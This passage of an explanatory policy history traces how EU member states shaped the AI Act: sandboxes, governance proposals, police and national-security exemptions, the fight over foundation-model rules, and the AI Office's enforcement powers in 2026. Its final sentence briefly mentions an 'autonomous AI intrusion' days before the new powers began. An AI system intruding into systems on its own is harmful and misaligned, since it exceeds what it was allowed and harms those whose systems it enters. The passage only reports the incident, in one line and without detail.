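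The Dutch draft said that authorities "may establish" sandboxes. The Act went further in Article 57, which requires every member state to have at least one, alone or with others. Whether the sandboxes yield useful lessons will depend on how candid the exit reports are. A company has little reason to let an authority publish an account of its legal problems, so other companies may see only the annual summaries.

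### Enforcement and new partners

The Commission had left enforcement of the high-risk rules mainly to national authorities. Some governments doubted that every country could find enough people able to inspect complex AI systems. The Czech options ranged from keeping this arrangement to letting the Commission investigate high-risk systems itself in exceptional cases. The intermediate options were EU testing facilities, a shared pool of experts and a fast-track procedure that three member states could trigger together to get urgent help.

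Slovakia had circulated a non-paper on the subject in December 2021 and held three days of workshops in September 2022. This work led to the joint *Non-paper on AI governance* (2022) by Belgium, Bulgaria, Latvia, Slovakia and Slovenia. The five governments supported the Czech plan to reach a general approach by the end of the year but wanted stronger governance first, because "once set up, governance structures tend to last".

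They asked for a permanent EU mechanism to help national authorities with technical tests and legal interpretation. They also wanted the AI Board or the Commission to monitor how AI systems affect society and each other, as the European Systemic Risk Board monitors risks to the whole financial system. Finally, they wanted a contingency plan in case too few bodies were available to check AI products, as had happened with medical software.

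The five represented only about 6% of the EU's population, so their votes did not threaten the presidency. But Denmark wanted similar things and had drafted articles to achieve them. In its October comments, Belgium supported Danish wording that would require the Commission to create the pool of experts if the AI Board asked for it, and would let national authorities refer EU-wide cases about general-purpose AI to the Commission.

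The same comments contain another joint proposal, from Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Estonia, Hungary, Slovakia and Spain, on common specifications. These are technical rules that the Commission can write when the standards organisations have not produced suitable standards. The seven governments wanted the Commission to use this power only as a last resort. It would first have to request a standard, and would have to repeal its own rules once a standard was published.

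| Document | Governments | Signatories of the 2020 paper among them |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch position paper on sandboxes, September 2022 | Netherlands, with Belgium supporting parts of the text | 2 |
| Slovenian non-paper on the definition, October 2022 | Slovenia | 0 |
| Joint proposal on common specifications, October 2022 | Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Estonia, Hungary, Slovakia, Spain | 4 |
| Joint non-paper on governance, October 2022 | Belgium, Bulgaria, Latvia, Slovakia, Slovenia | 2 |

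By the autumn of 2022, the fourteen were no longer acting as a group on these questions. Governments looked for partners on each article and often found them among countries that had not signed in 2020. They did the same on other laws. In *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2022), the Dutch economy minister, Adriaansens, sent parliament the sandbox paper and a non-paper on cybersecurity that the Netherlands had written with Denmark and Germany.

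The joint proposal on common specifications came closest to becoming law word for word. Article 41 of the final Act contains its main conditions, the duty to repeal, and a procedure for member states to challenge a specification. But Belgium had explained that the seven wanted to match the rules in the new machinery law, so they were largely asking the EU to be consistent.

The five-state paper was less successful. The final Act provides for a panel of independent experts and EU support for testing, and an AI Office within the Commission supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities still enforce most of the high-risk rules. The Act uses "systemic risk" only for the most capable general-purpose models, which is much narrower than the society-wide monitoring the five states wanted. The AI Office probably resulted more from the later dispute over those models than from a paper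 written before ChatGPT came out.

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, so the authorities have not yet had to enforce them. It also gave member states more time to set up their sandboxes. Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The five governments had asked for a plan for bottlenecks in checking AI products, and the seven had negotiated over what the Commission could do if standards were late.

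## Police powers and foundation models, 2022 to 2023

In 2023 the Council had to agree on a final text with the Parliament. The hardest subjects were how freely police and security services could use AI, and whether the Act should regulate foundation models, the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT. A broad group of governments defended police powers, while France, Germany and Italy led the opposition to rules for foundation models. Only France and Italy were prominent in both groups.

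### The governments behind the security exemptions

Much of the public evidence on the police negotiations comes from internal minutes that journalists obtained. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, analysed more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings for the newsroom Investigate Europe and spoke to people who had attended. They report that France's representative told the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence from the Act "must be maintained at all costs", and that eight governments supported France at a later meeting.

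Other governments took the lead on specific technologies: emotion recognition, which infers people's feelings from their faces or voices; live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people; and predictive policing, which estimates who is likely to commit a crime.

| Demand | Governments named in the records | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Leave national security outside the Act | France, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania, Sweden | Yes |
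| Keep emotion recognition available to the police | Denmark, Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia | Yes, the ban covers only workplaces and education |
| Allow live facial recognition for more crimes | France, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Hungary, Italy, Latvia | Mostly no, the list has 16 crimes |
| Exempt prisons and border zones from the limits on live facial recognition | Greece | Yes, through a recital |
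| Avoid a complete ban on predictive policing | Spain, Czech Republic, Finland, Ireland | Yes, the ban is partial |

The nine governments in the first row represented about 43% of the EU's population, according to the figures for 2023 in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022). They could have blocked the Act on their own.

The lists are probably incomplete. Denmark is missing from the first row, although it had asked for the same exclusion a year before the French ambassador spoke. In its written comments of November 2021, which the Council of the EU circulated, Denmark wanted a clause that "clearly and effectively excludes national security from the scope". The Commission had proposed to exclude only military systems.

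By June 2022 most governments supported an explicit exclusion: "a vast majority in the Council strongly supports" it, the Czech presidency wrote in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022). The draft at the end of the French presidency already contained one, and the Czech questions were only about its wording. France was therefore defending a text that most governments already wanted when its ambassador asked that November for the exclusion to be "maintained".

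The evidence of French leadership is better on a narrower point. Maggiore and colleagues found that France, in a document of 24 November 2023, asked that the police be able to search for people by visible signs of religion or political opinion, such as a badge. The request covered people involved in violent extremism or posing a terrorist risk.

Police forces also lobbied together. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* describes the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers from the member states. One internal document credits the group with "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and exceptions for the police. If the police wrote that document, they may have overstated their success. Still, a shared police lobby would help explain why so many governments made similar demands without a joint paper.

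### What the Parliament conceded

In June 2023 the Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition in public spaces without exceptions, along with most emotion recognition and predictive policing. On 24 November the Spanish presidency told the ambassadors in a Council note that it was aware of the member states' "very limited flexibilities" on these bans. It proposed accepting a few of them in reduced form and treating most of the other uses as high-risk.

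The presidency was less confident about national security because the Parliament refused the Council's wording. The presidency suggested a compromise that would confirm national security as a member-state responsibility but explicitly exclude only military and defence systems. A list of the Council's demands from the December trilogue, which Henning published in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, used this weaker wording.

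The final Article 2(3) goes further than that list and also excludes systems used "exclusively" for national security, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The last phrase means that the exclusion also covers a private company working for an intelligence service. It is very close to the wording of Denmark's 2021 draft, "regardless of which entity is carrying out those activities". A source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that this had been one of the toughest battles "and we lost it".

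The national security exemption is limited to systems used "exclusively" for that purpose. The Act does not apply to a facial recognition system that an intelligence service uses only to find foreign spies, but it does apply if the police then use the same system to look for a burglar. Maggiore and colleagues warn that the police could "freely" target protests whenever they have national security concerns, though ordinary crowd control would not qualify. However, the authorities decide what counts as national security, often in secret, and outsiders may have no way to check.

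On the bans in Article 5, the Council got most of what it wanted, with some losses:

- **Emotion recognition.** The Act bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, as the Council had proposed. Police and border authorities may use it as a high-risk system.
- **Live facial recognition.** The police may use it to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in serious crimes. The Council's list had 19 types of crime. The final list has 16, without computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. A court or independent authority must approve each use. In urgent cases the police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours, where the Council had wanted 48.
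- **Predictive policing.** The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Software may still support a human assessment that rests on facts linked to a crime.
- **Biometric categorisation.** The Act bans systems that infer traits such as religion or political opinion from biometric data, but exempts some police work. The Council had asked for an exception where the trait had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. The final exemption has no such condition, although a recital gives only mild examples, such as sorting images by hair colour.

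Police forces also received concessions on transparency and timing. They register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and the EU's large migration and police databases have until the end of 2030 to comply.

### The arguments over security

The governments argued that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that the police already relied on these tools. Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement", and Denmark's ambassador said that any ban on emotion recognition should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination.

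Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that the national security exclusion conflicts with Court of Justice rulings from 2020 and 2022. The Court held in those cases that telecommunications companies that store data for security purposes remain subject to EU law. The privacy law at issue also excluded state security, but the Court read that clause narrowly. It might read the AI Act's exclusion the same way, though the "type of entity" wording makes that harder.

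Critics and defenders also disagreed about how well other laws protect people. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expected the exemptions to have little effect because national constitutions still apply. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replied that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected are often the least able to complain. Her objection is stronger for secret surveillance, because people cannot challenge a search they never hear about.

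At least one government, Austria, shared some of these concerns. At the final adoption in May 2024, it said that the exceptions for live facial recognition went too far. In the statement, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), it also wanted a ban in principle on using facial recognition on recorded footage.

### The non-paper on foundation models

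The Council's general approach covered general-purpose AI systems but left the details to the Commission. The Parliament wanted duties for foundation models in the law itself. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency tried to combine the two positions through a "tiered approach", with basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for "high-impact" models. The stricter duties would include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its release (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

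France and Germany asked for this approach to be withdrawn at a meeting on 10 November, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly left early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would have put the Act's chances that day at 10% at most, but a few days later he put them at 50%.

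On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They supported the Act as a whole but wanted it to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models, and they rejected the two tiers. For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing what a model can do and where it fails. The card might include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could check how developers applied the cards. No sanctions would apply at first, but the EU could create them after an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the problem.

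The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself", and they opposed "un-tested norms" for a young technology. They also wanted European companies to be able to compete. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they feared that a code binding only the largest providers, mostly American, would make customers trust smaller European ones less.

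The argument for regulating only uses is reasonable up to a point. The same model can write a poem or reject a job applicant, and only the second use is likely to do serious harm. But hiring is a high-risk use, so a small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has to assess the tool's risks, even though it knows little about how the model was made and cannot change it. A good model card would tell the company more about the model but would not oblige the developer to fix anything. Regulating only uses could therefore put more of the burden on the small companies that the three governments wanted to protect.

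### Lobbying and the replies

There is fairly good evidence that AI companies lobbied for this position. Foo reported for Reuters, citing unnamed sources, that the French start-up Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had lobbied their governments. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI Act at risk* (2023), attributed the change of course to pressure from domestic AI companies. France and Germany themselves argued openly that companies such as Mistral would suffer under the tiered approach.

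The effect of the lobbying is less clear. France had already signed the 2020 paper asking for a narrow law, and Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, argued generally for regulating "the applications and not the technology", according to The Decoder. Italy also signed the 2023 paper with France and Germany, although it had no leading AI start-up to defend.

Other technology companies welcomed the move. DIGITALEUROPE (2023) supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency, and warned that selling one AI product could cost a company with 50 employees over €300,000. That figure is for products, however, and is little evidence of what rules would cost the developers of foundation models.

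One official in the Parliament called the non-paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The Parliament's negotiators thought it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the burden on smaller companies. Researchers objected that the code would amount to a statement of principles without an external check. This was slightly unfair, as the non-paper did mention a body that could check the model cards, though it would have had no sanctions.

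### Three large states and a missing fourth

On the 2023 voting figures, France, Germany and Italy represented 47.07% of the EU's population, but three states cannot block a law alone. The other 24 represented about 53%, less than the 65% normally needed to pass a law. But under the treaty, the majority counts as reached when no more than three governments oppose the law.

| Governments against or abstaining | Share of EU population | Could they block? |
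|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 47.07% | No, they need a fourth state |
| France, Germany, Italy, Malta | 47.19% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 31.69% | No, too few people |

Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 21 November that the Council was unlikely to find a qualified majority for binding rules. This assumed that at least one government besides the paper's three signatories would vote against them or abstain. The assumption was fair, because Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* had reported that "several" governments opposed the tiered approach. No fourth government signed the paper, but the presidency could not safely ignore it.

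### The December deal

Ten days after the non-paper, the Spanish presidency sent the ambassadors a new compromise. The draft, in a second note from the Council of the EU, kept the two tiers. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, inform the companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning possible serious harm across the EU, would have extra duties. Developers could follow a code of practice to show that they complied, and according to a footnote, model cards would be mentioned.

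The negotiators agreed on these rules in the first 22 hours of the December trilogue, before they settled the police exemptions. The final Act follows the same structure.

| Request in the non-paper | Final Act | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses, not models | Binding duties for all general-purpose models, lighter for many open-source ones | No |
| No second tier | Extra testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | No |
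| Model cards | Required documentation with much of the same content | Mostly |
| Codes of conduct in place of legal duties | Codes of practice as a way to comply with legal duties | Partly |
| A governance body | The AI Office, with stronger powers | Yes |
| No sanctions at first | No fines for the first year | Partly |

The three governments lost on the main principle but influenced how companies comply. They also lost ground on the threshold for systemic risk. The November draft presumed that a model was highly capable if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The final Act sets the threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, so more models exceed it.

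### The endorsement of February 2024

The governments still had to approve the deal. France tried to gather enough opposition to change or reject it, according to Bertuzzi (2024), but Belgium, which now held the presidency, refused to reopen the text. Germany dropped its resistance on 30 January, after Wissing became isolated in the coalition government. Italy decided not to oppose the Act because it was chairing the G7, where AI was an important subject.

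Without Germany, France had little chance of blocking the deal. Even with Italy, and with Austria and Slovakia, which had recorded other concerns, it would have fallen short of the required 35% of the EU population. The French government was also divided. Its economy ministry disliked the rules for models, but its culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders, and its interior ministry was satisfied with the police exemptions. France's success on security therefore weakened its opposition on foundation models, though there is no evidence of an explicit trade.

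The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2024) lists accompanying statements by Austria, Slovakia and the Commission. In its *AT Protokollerklärung* (2024), Austria regretted that the deal had not removed all its concerns about data and consumer protection. The Slovak Republic (2024) asked for more guidance on the definition of AI and noted that governments could still regulate private, non-professional uses.

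France's conditions appear in the European Commission's *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024). The Commission promised an expert group to help avoid duplicate procedures, and a template for training-data summaries that would balance trade secrets against copyright. It also promised to consider how quickly models improve when it updated the criteria for them. France endorsed these promises in its own statement in May 2024.

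The French economy ministry told Agence Europe that "we have been heard" (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*). But Open Future concluded in *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) that France had backed down on copyright transparency and on the threshold, which France considered too low. Open Future's account fits the text better, because the duties and the threshold stayed in place and France obtained only assurances about how the Commission would apply the rules.

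### The code of practice in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and others signed the code of practice. Mistral accepted a code linked to binding duties two years after France opposed such duties, citing the company's interests.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand information, access models for testing, and require changes. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The three governments had wanted sanctions to depend on repeated breaches and a new impact assessment, but the Act made them available from a set date.

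The AI Office still prefers to talk to companies first, and the European Commission calls technical discussions with them its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. Some smaller companies want a firmer response. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, criticised Europe's "silence" about an autonomous AI intrusion that took place days before the new powers began.
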